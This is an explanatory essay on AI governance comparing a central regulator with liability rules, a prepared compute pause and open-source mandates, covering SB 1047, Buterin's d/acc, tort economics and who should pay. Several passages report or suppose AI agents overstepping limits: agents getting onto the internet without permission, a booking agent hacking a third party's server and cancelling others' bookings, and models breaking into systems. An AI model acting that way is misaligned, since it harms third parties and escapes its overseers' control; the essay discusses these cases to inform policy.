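# Liability rules, temporary pauses and open-source mandates as alternatives to a central AI regulator

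## The single regulator and the proposed alternatives

The most familiar way for governments to limit the dangers of advanced AI is a central regulator, a single public agency with the power to license, approve, restrict or forbid AI models before they do harm. Alternatives that do without such an agency include making those who cause harm pay for it, preparing a way to slow AI development for a year or two, and requiring companies to share their technology. Most of these proposals concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They must also specify whether duties fall on the developer that builds a model, the deployer that offers it as a service, or the user who puts it to work.

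### The case for one agency

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) uses three existing American agencies as models for an AI regulator, namely the Food and Drug Administration, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies an aircraft's design and then separately its production. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how an AI agency's powers might grow in steps. At first, a developer would only have to notify the government before a large training run, the months of computation that produce a model. Later it would have to file a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, and eventually it may need permission to start. Auditors would check data centres for undeclared runs. After training, independent testers would examine the model, and the agency would decide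 whether the developer may release it or must first add safeguards or train it further. An agency that grants licences can also revoke them, which amounts to a recall, at least for a model that runs only on its developer's own servers.

The main attraction of licensing is timing. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) note that a company needs a licence before it acts, whereas a fine punishes a breach afterwards. They think this matters especially for AI because models can develop dangerous abilities unexpectedly and copies spread fast. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access, and within a week users had posted its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on several websites. No agency can recall a model once its weights have spread this way. Anderljung and colleagues would therefore consider requiring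 licences for development as well as release. They also thought that licensing might be too burdensome for the AI systems of 2023, and wanted to reserve it for the riskiest activities.

An agency can also demand information. Belfield wrote in 2024 that, until recently, governments learned of a new model when its developer announced it or chose to tell them. And an agency can bind every firm, including those that would never sign a voluntary promise. This is easier when there are few firms, and Belfield expects a regulator to deal with five to ten companies because frontier training needs huge, visible and expensive data centres.

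The idea has had support inside the industry for some time. *Certified Safe* (2024) cites Senate testimony in favour of licensing from Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, and Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND. The most far-reaching version so far is Sanders and Casar's bill of September 2026, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It would create a cabinet-level agency, pause advanced AI development until that agency has rules and a review process in place, and punish evasion with up to 20 years in prison. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, adds that the agency would issue permits, have full access to developers' data centres, and decide for itself which AI counts as "advanced". The sponsors' press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of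 Sen. Bernie Sanders), cites a July 2026 incident in which more than 1,000 of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) got onto the internet without permission, and the company took nearly two weeks to find out. That delay gives the sponsors a fair argument for outside oversight.

### California's SB 1047

In August 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, and the governor vetoed it a month later. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations costing more than $100 million. It also covered versions that a company made by fine-tuning (training a finished model further on extra data) if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

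Before training, the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, build in a way to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Outside auditors would check compliance every year.

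The liability clause, which AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces in full, let the state's Attorney General sue a developer that broke these rules. If the breach caused death, injury or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the state could claim up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and up to 30% for a later breach. For a model at the threshold, the maximum penalties were $10 million and $30 million. The Attorney General could also seek damages and a court order. Much depended on whether the developer had taken reasonable care, and a court would consider how good its safety protocol was, whether it had followed the protocol, and how the protocol compared with those of its rivals.

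SB 1047 did not require anyone to approve a model. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes an earlier draft that put a dedicated Frontier Model Division in charge. The final version had only a nine-member board, which would approve regulations and guidance written by another state agency. The bill therefore fell short of creating a central regulator, and much of its force came from lawsuits.

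In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The governor added that California must not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

### Buterin's case for caution

Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the Ethereum blockchain, makes a similar complaint from a different starting point. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) defends a programme he calls decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration (d/acc). Its followers want to speed up technology, but they favour technologies that protect people over those that help attackers, and they avoid handing more power to central authorities. For example, better air filtering slows any airborne epidemic, and buildings can adopt it one at a time. Critics in the AI safety community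 replied that this would take decades, while superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) might be six years off. Buterin found this the most compelling argument against his earlier writing, and his proposals on regulation respond to it.

His first reason to be wary of regulation is that it tends to fit the technology of its day too closely. SB 1047 counted training costs, and within months the Chinese developer DeepSeek had trained a state-of-the-art model for about $6 million, while newer models such as OpenAI's o1 were shifting costs from training to use. The criticism is a good one, but it applies only to the dollar half of the threshold. The other half was a number of computing operations, which a state agency would have revised every year from 2027. The dollar figures could change only with inflation, so a cheap and powerful model would have stayed outside the law however the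 agency revised the number of operations.

Belfield, who supports regulation, concedes that his scheme loses much of its point if better algorithms make enormous computing budgets unnecessary. Regulators could instead tie the rules to what a model can do, and The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reports that OpenAI asked Congress for such "capability-based" rules in September 2026. But often nobody knows what a model can do until its developer has trained it, which is why Belfield counts computing power. An agency that wants to step in before training therefore has to rely on a proxy that goes out of date.

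Buterin also thinks that armed forces are the most likely source of a disaster with superintelligent AI, and that any government would by default exempt its own military, and companies that work closely with it, from safety rules. SB 1047 gives this view slight support. It applied only to non-governmental bodies, and its safety duties did not apply where they strictly conflicted with a federal contract, though a state could hardly have bound the Pentagon in any case. The objection does not count specifically against a central regulator, because Buterin admits that liability rules do not reach militaries either.

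His broadest objection is that "the center is often itself the source of risk". He cites Covid, saying that government-funded research may have started the pandemic and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus is airborne. The first claim is unproven, as he acknowledges by writing "may", and neither example involves an agency that licenses products. He is also arguing there against central control in general, and his most extreme example is a scheme to fit everyone with a surveillance device. His argument still supports a more modest worry about an AI regulator, that a single body's mistakes would affect everyone.

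Others distrust the companies that ask for regulation. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* cites critics close to the White House who think these companies want to protect their dominance and raise costs for smaller competitors. OpenAI says the rules should apply only to the handful of companies that build the most powerful models.

### Three other designs

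Buterin looked for rules that would raise these worries least, and came up with two, liability and a prepared pause. The case for liability begins with an externality, a cost that falls on someone other than the party whose decision caused it. Suppose a developer skips a month of safety tests and gains a month of revenue. If the model then helps a criminal shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients bear the loss. Tort law, which lets a person who suffers harm sue whoever is responsible, can make the developer bear that cost instead. Under a negligence rule, the hospital must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, for instance by leaving out a test that careful developers run. Under strict liability, the hospital only has to show that the model caused the harm, so even a developer that ran every test pays. Compensatory damages cover the hospital's loss,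 and punitive damages may be added to punish or deter.

Buterin likes liability because it doesn't require lawmakers to predict the technology. They define the harm, and companies work out how to avoid it. He would put much of the liability on users, with deployers and developers as a backstop because they have the money to pay. Liability is weakest for the largest harms, some of which are uninsurable, meaning they are too large for any defendant or insurer to cover. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) points out that liability for human extinction is useless because nobody would be alive to pay. One proposed remedy is to charge extra for near misses, which are harms small enough to compensate that came about in a way that could have led to a catastrophe.

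If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want a soft pause prepared in advance, which could cut the world's available compute (the computing power used to train and run models) by about 90–99% for one to two years. Training compute has grown very quickly. By Belfield's figures, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, 10,000 times as many as GPT-2. The cut would work through industrial AI chips that stop unless international bodies keep renewing their permission. Buterin expects the arrangement to do developers little harm until someone uses it. He calls both liability and the pause "temporary stopgaps", since whatever needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later. This is partly because of improving algorithmic efficiency, as researchers find methods that need less compute to reach a given level of ability. The stopgaps are meant to buy time for the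 defensive technologies of d/acc.

Open-source mandates come from a wider group of writers. Buterin praises open-source projects and wants new ways to fund them, but does not propose a legal duty to publish. A mandate can be such a duty or a condition of public money or market access, and it may cover a model's weights, code, training data or research methods. Anyone can download, run and fine-tune an open-weight model, but a hospital may be unable to find out which medical records the model was trained on. With a fully open-source model, the code and data are public too, and another team with enough compute could rebuild it. Writers often fail to distinguish the two. Anderljung and colleagues, for example, call any model freely available online "open-source", even if its licence restricts what people may do with it.

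### Between no rules and one agency

American proposals of 2026 cover most of the range between leaving developers alone and requiring them to get permission. President Trump's executive order of 2 June is near the permissive end. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, it invites developers to show new models to the government for up to 30 days and states that it authorises no compulsory licensing. Some bills would mainly create a right to sue. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists two, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, which would make operators and developers of AI agents liable for hacking.

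Other proposals go further and would let the government stop a model, some more easily than others. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that under a bill drafted by the AI company Anthropic, the Department of Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge before stopping a model. The department could act only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people dead or seriously injured. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order directly. The American AI Security Act would require a National Security Agency review before release, but the developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline of 30 days, or 60 with an extension.

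The Sanders–Casar permits and a framework from Representative Pramila Jayapal, not yet a bill, are among the strictest proposals. Under Jayapal's framework, an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports. Lawmakers can also combine designs. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft with both a duty of care for AI firms and a power to block their models. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, but Lau, Frame and colleagues could not yet tell what form any AI legislation would take (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

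All three alternatives need public power. Liability needs courts that can force a developer to hand over evidence and then to pay. It may also need rules that apply before any harm occurs. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* answers its own objection about extinction by having developers deposit money in advance and lose it if, for example, they deploy a model without an independent safety certificate. Somebody has to decide who may issue those certificates, which makes liability more like licensing. A soft pause needs governments that make chip manufacturers fit the controls, inspectors who check them, and international bodies, probably under a treaty, that decide when to withhold permission. An open-source mandate needs an official who can judge whether a company has published everything it must, and can fine it or cut off its funding if it has not.

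## How liability changes a developer's decisions

Supporters of liability expect a company to spend more on preventing harm if it must pay for the harm it causes. Economists use a standard model to predict how much more it will spend and when liability will fail.

### The standard model of care

Let x be what a developer spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and h the size of the harm. Care and expected harm together cost society x + p(x)h, and the best level of care minimizes this sum. A developer will normally run the most useful tests first, so each further dollar buys less safety than the last. It should stop spending when one more dollar lowers expected harm by one dollar, or when −p′(x)h = 1.

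Suppose a precaution costs $50 million and cuts the chance of a $10 billion harm from 2% to 1%. Expected harm falls from $200 million to $100 million, so society gains $50 million after paying for the precaution.

Without liability, the developer has little reason to take this precaution beyond keeping its customers and its reputation. If it delays a release for more tests, it may lose market share to a less cautious rival, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out.

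Under strict liability the developer's expected cost is x + p(x)h, the same sum that society wants to minimise, so it takes the precaution. Under negligence it also takes the precaution if courts expect it to, because spending $50 million protects it from lawsuits, while skipping the precaution exposes it to $200 million in expected damages. In practice, courts do not calculate the right level of care. They usually treat a breach of industry safety standards as strong evidence of carelessness, according to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) concludes that voluntary AI standards therefore already have legal force in America.

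Under negligence the victims bear the remaining 1% chance of disaster, an expected loss of $100 million, and under strict liability the developer does. This affects whether the developer releases the model. If the release would earn $80 million after the cost of the precaution, a developer facing only negligence goes ahead, leaving society $20 million worse off, while one facing strict liability holds back. Economists call this a difference in the level of activity rather than the level of care. The usual illustration is a truck driver who takes a longer route because it is prettier. The extra miles endanger more pedestrians, but hardly any court would call the choice negligent.

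The calculation changes if the model also benefits people who do not pay for it. If those benefits are worth $60 million, the release would leave society $40 million better off, but strict liability would prevent it. The law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that governments should reward such benefits directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, thinks subsidies are too imprecise. If a user asks for computer code that a criminal could misuse, a developer facing strict liability has a strong reason to refuse, even if the user is probably harmless, and a general grant for AI research does not change that. Ramakrishnan seems right about everyday coding help, but his argument is weaker for an ability such as designing new pathogens, which he accepts could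 plausibly count as abnormally dangerous.

Ramakrishnan and Weil also disagree about how much negligence law leaves out. In a manuscript of July 2026, Weil argues that negligence cannot reach failures that current science can neither predict nor prevent, because a court cannot name any precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing such a model can itself be careless. A Pennsylvania court, for instance, held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also looked for AI developers that had argued in court that their model's dangerous behaviour was unpredictable, and found none; the developers all argued that they had taken reasonable care. The gap in negligence law therefore looks smaller than the textbook model implies, though closing it depends on juries being willing to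 find the release itself negligent.

Strict liability's clearest advantage is that it encourages research into new safety methods. Suppose a developer could spend $30 million on research that would halve the remaining 1% risk, saving $50 million in expected harm. Under strict liability, the research is worth paying for. Under negligence, the developer gains little from it, since a court will rarely blame a developer for not using a method that nobody has invented. Weil says that van der Merwe and colleagues concede this point, but they are more guarded. They note that negligence can also push firms beyond what regulations require once a better practice has become standard in the industry.

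### Developers that cannot pay

The model assumes that the developer can pay for any harm it causes. A firm with only $2 billion to lose would go bankrupt in the $10 billion disaster, so its loss would stop at $2 billion. The same $50 million precaution would cut its expected loss by only $20 million, from $40 million to $20 million, so the firm would not take it, even though society would still gain $100 million. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof. Under strict liability, the precaution is worth its cost only to a firm with at least $5 billion to lose.

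A negligence rule works somewhat better. A firm that takes the precaution escapes liability altogether, so the $2 billion firm would save the whole $40 million. That is still less than the precaution costs, but any firm with more than $2.5 billion to lose would now save money by taking it.

Ramakrishnan uses this effect as an argument against strict liability for catastrophes. In one of his examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets must choose between three safety programmes for a model that might cause $200 billion of damage. The last two columns of the table are calculated from his figures.

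| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Cost plus expected harm to society | Expected cost to the firm under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4,000M | $100M |
| Basic | $10M | 1% | $2,010M | $60M |
| Advanced | $50M | 0.5% | $1,050M | $75M |
| Comprehensive | $200M | 0.1% | $400M | $205M |

Strict liability leads the firm to choose the basic programme, although society would want the comprehensive one. A negligence rule would reduce this problem but not remove it. Ramakrishnan says that negligence would give the firm a significant incentive to adopt either of the more expensive programmes, but his numbers support this only for the advanced programme, and only if a court would accept it as reasonable care. The firm would then pay $50 million and be safe from lawsuits, rather than pay $60 million for the basic programme. If courts insisted on the comprehensive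 programme, complying would cost $200 million, and the firm would do better to stay with the basic one and risk bankruptcy.

According to Ramakrishnan, a negligence rule lets a company's chief lawyer tell its leaders that good testing may save the firm after a disaster. Strict liability removes that argument and leaves more of the decision about testing to executives and programmers who may worry less about risk.

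Liability can make a company more reckless. If a developer has already caused enough damage to bankrupt it once the case is decided, it has little more to lose and may rush out a riskier product in the hope of earning enough to survive. For developers with too few assets to cover the harm they might cause, Weil proposes compulsory insurance and extra damages after near misses, both of which would need new rules.

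### Shavell's four tests

In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell proposed four factors for choosing between liability and safety regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, how likely it is to escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. He thought knowledge and running costs usually favour liability, while inability to pay and the chance of escaping a lawsuit favour regulation.

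Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the company, which makes sense when the company understands the risks better than officials do, as is plainly the case in frontier AI. Even the independent testers depend on the developers. Ramakrishnan notes that former employees of the big AI companies founded and largely staff many of the leading testing groups, and that these groups rely on the companies for access to models. However, the threat of lawsuits gives a developer a reason not to learn about dangers. If it tests for a danger and finds one, its records may help a future claimant prove that the model caused the harm and that the company knew of the risk. Proof that the company knew can lead to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan considers this disincentive to test especially worrying because society relies so heavily on these companies to discover what their models might do.

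A developer's ability to pay damages depends on the size of the harm. A large developer can compensate the family of a user who died or a firm whose files a model deleted, but it could not compensate all the victims of an epidemic.

Developers are likely to escape liability for many kinds of harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that someone whose bank password has been stolen may never find out that the thief used AI, let alone which model. Damage to an election gives no individual voter an obvious claim. The problem is worse with open-weight models, because the developer keeps no record of what users do with them. A developer worried about lawsuits might even prefer to publish its weights for this reason, although doing so makes misuse more likely.

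Courts sometimes make it easier for claimants to prove causation. In *Zuchowicz v. United States*, a federal appeals court held that if an act was negligent because it made a certain kind of accident more likely, and such an accident happened, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. Judges also tend to require less proof when the defendant was clearly careless. But a claimant must still identify a defendant, and a victim who does not know that AI was involved will not sue anyone.

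Running costs are harder to judge. Courts deal with an AI company only after something has gone wrong, whereas an agency has to supervise every company all the time. But this saves less when there are only a handful of frontier developers to supervise, and a single technical lawsuit can take years and require expensive expert witnesses. Strict liability would shorten trials because nobody would have to argue about what reasonable care means for a new kind of software. Ramakrishnan would get some of the same saving within negligence law by letting a jury infer carelessness from a chatbot's behaviour alone, for instance when it urges a teenager to commit suicide.

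Together, the tests favour liability for moderate harms that are easy to trace. They favour regulation for catastrophes, because the developer's ability to pay for the damage then matters more than almost any other factor.

### Gap-filler or centrepiece

Van der Merwe and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in May 2024. They saw tort law as a useful stopgap until the United States had proper AI regulation, and as a supplement afterwards. If forced to choose between the two, they would probably choose regulation. Weil replied that August that liability should be the main policy, with other policies filling the gaps.

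Both sides agree that regulators know less about frontier models than developers do. Van der Merwe and colleagues value tort law partly because courts can judge each case on its facts, while a regulator must keep rewriting its rules as the technology changes. They also think companies would find it harder to capture dozens of courts than one agency. But they doubt whether judges and juries understand the technology well enough, and worry that many of the experts who could advise the courts have ties to the industry. Weil answers that a regulator has to estimate the same risks earlier and with less evidence. By the time of a trial, a system has failed in a particular way, and the jury can learn from that failure. This argument holds for accidents that people survive and can study, but not for a danger whose first sign is a catastrophe.

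Van der Merwe and colleagues fear that strict liability could discourage innovation that does more good than harm. Weil contends that regulation would hold back at least as much innovation for the same reduction in risk, because an agency will make some rules too strict and others too lax, whereas the threat of damages makes developers look for the cheapest way to cut their own risks. This holds only as far as the damages a developer expects to pay match the real risk, and they fall short if the developer could not pay in full.

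Courts can also take years or even decades to reach a final judgment on a claim, and most good claims end in a settlement, which leaves no precedent for later cases. Weil accepts this and wants legislatures to set the liability rules in advance, since companies respond to what they expect to pay. But relying on legislatures weakens his case for putting liability first. Van der Merwe and colleagues turned to tort law because they could not be sure that legislators would act on regulation, and Weil's version needs legislators to act as well. His version may be somewhat easier to enact, because state legislatures can change tort law without waiting for Congress.

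Liability could make overconfident developers a bigger problem. A company that wrongly believes its model is safe expects to pay little in damages, so it releases the model while a more realistic rival holds back. Van der Merwe and colleagues would therefore require certain precautions of every frontier developer, however safe it believes its own model to be. Weil would require insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. A developer that could neither find an affordable policy nor raise enough capital to cover itself could not deploy. He admits that this requirement is partly regulation. It also depends on insurers, who have less access to the model, judging the danger better than the developer does.

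Weil acknowledges other limits. Liability may not deter developers if catastrophes usually happen without smaller accidents first. It cannot easily reach developers in other countries, and even a well-motivated company may be unable to keep out hackers working for a foreign state. Tort law also cannot handle some long chains of events. In one of his examples, Meta publishes a model, Chinese developers learn from it and catch up, OpenAI hurries in response, and its next model hurts someone. No court would hold Meta responsible, so Weil thinks open-source releases may need direct regulation.

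Ramakrishnan has since moved further towards regulation. In September 2024, he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous abilities had not yet appeared. In his 2026 article, he writes that they are now emerging. He still defends negligence as the basis of AI tort law, but wants outside experts or officials to have legal power to check that developers are investigating and reducing risks before harm occurs.

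### Objections from people worried about AI

Some AI safety groups support strict liability. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute published a model bill in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes. The institute argues that the public cannot trust the most powerful AI companies to take reasonable care. Others who fear an AI catastrophe oppose strict liability, mostly for reasons other than protecting the industry.

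Some consider strict liability unfair because nobody can yet guarantee how an advanced model will behave, so a developer could take every known precaution and still face ruin. One reply is that somebody has to bear the loss, and the victim had even less control over the model. If developers cannot make a model safe, that may also be a reason not to release it.

Critics also object to the comparison with dynamite, a standard example of what the law treats as abnormally dangerous, because everyone agrees that explosives are dangerous, while experts still disagree about catastrophic risk from AI. The critics have some support in American law, since courts rarely classify new activities as abnormally dangerous and generally do not hold sellers of dangerous objects strictly liable for what buyers do with them. A legislature could override both practices, so this objection mainly concerns what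 judges are likely to do on their own.

A more practical alternative is to keep fault-based liability but make the developer prove that it was careful. This would help claimants who cannot see inside the company, while still rewarding developers that take precautions. It may not go far enough for small claims, because victims will not sue if arguing about reasonable care costs more than the claim is worth, which leaves the developer in effect immune.

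Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would only partly remove developers' incentive to avoid learning about risks. Claimants would no longer need to prove carelessness, but evidence of it would still raise punitive damages. Proof that the model caused the harm would also become even more valuable to claimants, which would give developers a stronger reason not to produce it.

### Evidence from medicine and other fields

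American states have changed their malpractice laws at different times, which lets researchers test whether liability deters careless treatment. The economists Janet Currie and Bentley MacLeod used birth records from 1989 to 2001 to compare states before and after these changes. Caesarean sections and complications of labour became more common where states capped damages for pain and suffering. Both became less common where states limited the rule that lets a claimant collect the whole sum from whichever defendant has the most money. So the details of a liability rule can affect patients' health, and reducing one party's liability does not always reduce care overall.

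Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber found less benefit from liability in American military hospitals. Active-duty soldiers could not sue over negligent treatment there, but their family members could. When base hospitals closed, some patients moved to civilian care, where everyone could sue. Frakes and Gruber estimated that immunity from lawsuits cut inpatient spending by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients, though they called this evidence suggestive. If the estimate is right, some of what doctors do to avoid lawsuits costs money without making patients safer.

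Lawsuits may also deter companies through publicity. Ramakrishnan cites research finding that damage to a company's reputation deterred it more than the money it had to pay, and other work showing that private lawyers' investigations helped to start car recalls. He sees this as a modest advantage of negligence over strict liability, because claimants must dig for evidence of carelessness to win a negligence case. Liability also affects how much activity companies undertake. According to a legal scholar he quotes, vaccine research flourished and several new vaccines reached the market after Congress shielded manufacturers from much of their liability.

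We can learn little about AI catastrophes from the medical studies. Doctors treat many patients, and courts and insurers see malpractice claims every year, so everyone can learn what carelessness costs, whereas no AI catastrophe has ever happened. The studies are a better guide to the ordinary harms of chatbots, such as bad health advice.

### Liability in an AI race

Frontier developers race each other, which the standard model leaves out by assuming a single developer. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a recent formal paper, shows why fear of a catastrophe may not slow them down. In its model, a catastrophe hurts every competitor equally, whoever causes it. A company therefore faces the same loss whether it moves first or lets a rival do so, and the loss doesn't affect its decision. Liability could change this by making only the company that caused the catastrophe pay,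 but a catastrophe large enough to hurt every competitor is probably too large for any one company to pay for.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two reasons why companies go too fast. Each company wants to win the market, and each shares the risk of catastrophe with everyone else. In an illustrative model, three racing companies pass through the most dangerous period in 18 months, while a common rule on research effort would extend that period to 69 months. Gan then removes the two reasons one at a time. When racing at full speed carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, removing the contest for the market first closes 69% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. Averaged over both orders of removal, the contest accounts for 44% of the gap.

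These figures imply that making each company bear the full cost of the shared risk would close about 80% of the gap, or roughly 60% when the chance of catastrophe is 75%, even if the companies kept racing. Actual liability would close less of the gap, because a company can't pay more than its assets.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) also finds that making companies take others' losses into account would help. In its model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. Firms that give some weight to society's losses find it easier to keep to a safe pace and race at full speed in fewer circumstances. However, they cooperate only while their technology is not too far ahead of safety research, and once it is, both race. Liability introduced late in such a race might therefore achieve little.

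Experiments have not yet settled whether people would behave as these models predict. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) studied players who faced only a private risk and lists liability among the mechanisms to test next.

Many companies build products on another company's model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) examines what happens when the law makes the model's supplier pay for accidents. Safety spending becomes more valuable, because each accident avoided saves more money. But liability also makes the business less profitable, which reduces the reason to invest in it. Either effect can be larger, depending on how accident costs behave. In one case, neither safety spending nor profits change, because the supplier charges its customers higher fees to cover its liability.

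## Which party should pay

Lawmakers who rely on liability must decide whom a victim can sue. Buterin considers four possible defendants: users, deployers, developers, and the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over.

A hypothetical case shows how much the choice of who pays matters. Developer A builds a model, and deployer B turns it into a booking agent that customers can rent. User C, a small travel agency worth $200,000, asks the agent to book 40 rooms at hotel chain E, which has sold out. The agent discovers that D, a tour operator, has ignored a security update for 14 months on a server connected to E's reservation system. It breaks into that server, uses it to reach the reservation system and cancels other guests' bookings to free the rooms, damaging the database in the process. E loses $10 million.

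Something similar may already have happened on a tiny scale. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class.

To prove causation, a claimant normally has to show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. That is true of all four defendants here, since E would have lost nothing if A had not built the model, B had not rented it out, C had not asked for the rooms, or D had installed the update. Courts therefore also ask who was careless and who could have foreseen the harm. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that if culpability decided who paid, the people behind an agent might use its autonomy as an excuse. It suggests asking instead who could have prevented the harm and who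 has the money to repair it, though these may be different parties.

### Users

Buterin would hold the user liable first, because the user decides exactly how to use the AI, while the link between a model's design and its eventual use is often unclear. Users who might have to pay would prefer agents that do what they ask and check before doing anything else. He thinks this preference would steer developers towards tools that extend a person's abilities and away from systems that pursue their own aims. A tool that keeps responding to its user's intent would cause a catastrophe only if the user wanted one.

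He also worries that developers who carried the liability might keep their models closed, demand proof of identity, monitor their customers or refuse to serve whole regions. Placing liability closer to the user puts less pressure on developers to do so. But nobody can sue an anonymous user, so a law that relied on users to pay would need some way to identify them. That would bring back part of the surveillance he wants to avoid.

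User liability works badly in the hotel case. C asked only for rooms, so under a negligence rule it probably wouldn't be liable unless it had ignored warnings or told the agent not to ask for confirmation. Under strict liability, C would lose everything it owns, and E would still be $9.8 million short. C may also have had no way to choose a better agent. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that users understand their own purposes best but may not know about failures that companies further up the supply chain have already found.

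The classic objection to holding users liable is that they may be anonymous or too poor to pay. Buterin replies that the average customer of an AI developer is big enough to be worth suing. Such customers would want products that protect them from lawsuits, so developers would still have a reason to build them. This is plausible for accidents, because a bank has at least as much to fear as a travel agency from an agent that breaks into servers unasked. It is much less convincing for deliberate misuse, because the bank will not be liable for what a criminal does with the same model and so has no reason to pay for safeguards against criminals. The bank's demand for an agent that faithfully follows instructions does not protect against misuse either, since a criminal wants the same thing. Buterin accepts that the objection needs a further answer, so he would hold deployers and developers liable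 too.

Some vendors currently shift legal risk onto their customers. According to the security firm PromptArmor, the software company Docker disclaims liability for anything an AI agent does, foreseeable or not, and requires customers to defend the company against other people's claims. Vendors might offer better terms if their customers faced more lawsuits.

### Deployers

Deployer B chose the model and decided what the agent could reach and when it had to ask permission. Liability would give B a reason to keep the agent away from unfamiliar servers and to stop it when it misbehaved. B probably has logs of what C asked for and what the agent did, so E could prove much of its case if a court ordered B to hand them over. However, B may be a start-up with few assets. If C had downloaded a model and run it on its own computers, there would be no separate deployer to sue.

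One argument for making deployers pay is that an AI agent is like an employee. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that an employer legally responsible for an employee's wrong owes the employee's entire share of the damages. If the same rule covered agents, a company could not avoid liability by replacing its staff with software and blaming the software's autonomy.

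The comparison gets harder to apply when agents delegate work to other agents. Srinivasan (2026) describes systems in which one company's agent splits a task and passes the pieces to other companies' agents, in a combination that no person chose. B might not know which agents had worked for it. California already forbids defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own, but that rule does not help a court decide which of three companies is responsible.

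Srinivasan would require a record of every handover, showing which agent acted, its instructions, its output and who built it. Another of her options is to presume that the developer of the coordinating agent bears primary responsibility unless it proves otherwise. This presumption would also give the developer a reason to keep records, since it would need them to clear itself. Without the presumption, a company might be better off keeping no logs.

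### Developers

Unlike B and C, developer A can train the model to stop at a login page it has no right to pass, test whether it does, and correct a fault for every customer at once. A is also likely to be the richest of the four. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that frontier developers are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, with a share for companies that host or deploy a model if their own choices contributed.

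E's main difficulty would be proof. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that harms are hard to trace to particular design choices, especially since companies do not publish everything about how they manage risk. But Lior, like Ramakrishnan, thinks a court may sometimes infer fault from behaviour alone, such as when a self-driving car runs a red light. A booking agent that breaks into a stranger's server seems similar.

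A might reply that nobody could have foreseen the break-in. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, says in The Indian Express' *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?* that negligence could be hard to prove when a model behaves harmfully for the first time. This defence has weakened since July 2026. Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google have all disclosed break-ins by their own models. It quotes Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, who compares a careless developer to someone who keeps a tiger in an unlocked cage, not wanting it to hurt anyone but knowing that it could. Those incidents were simpler than the hotel case, because the companies were testing their own models and could not easily blame a customer.

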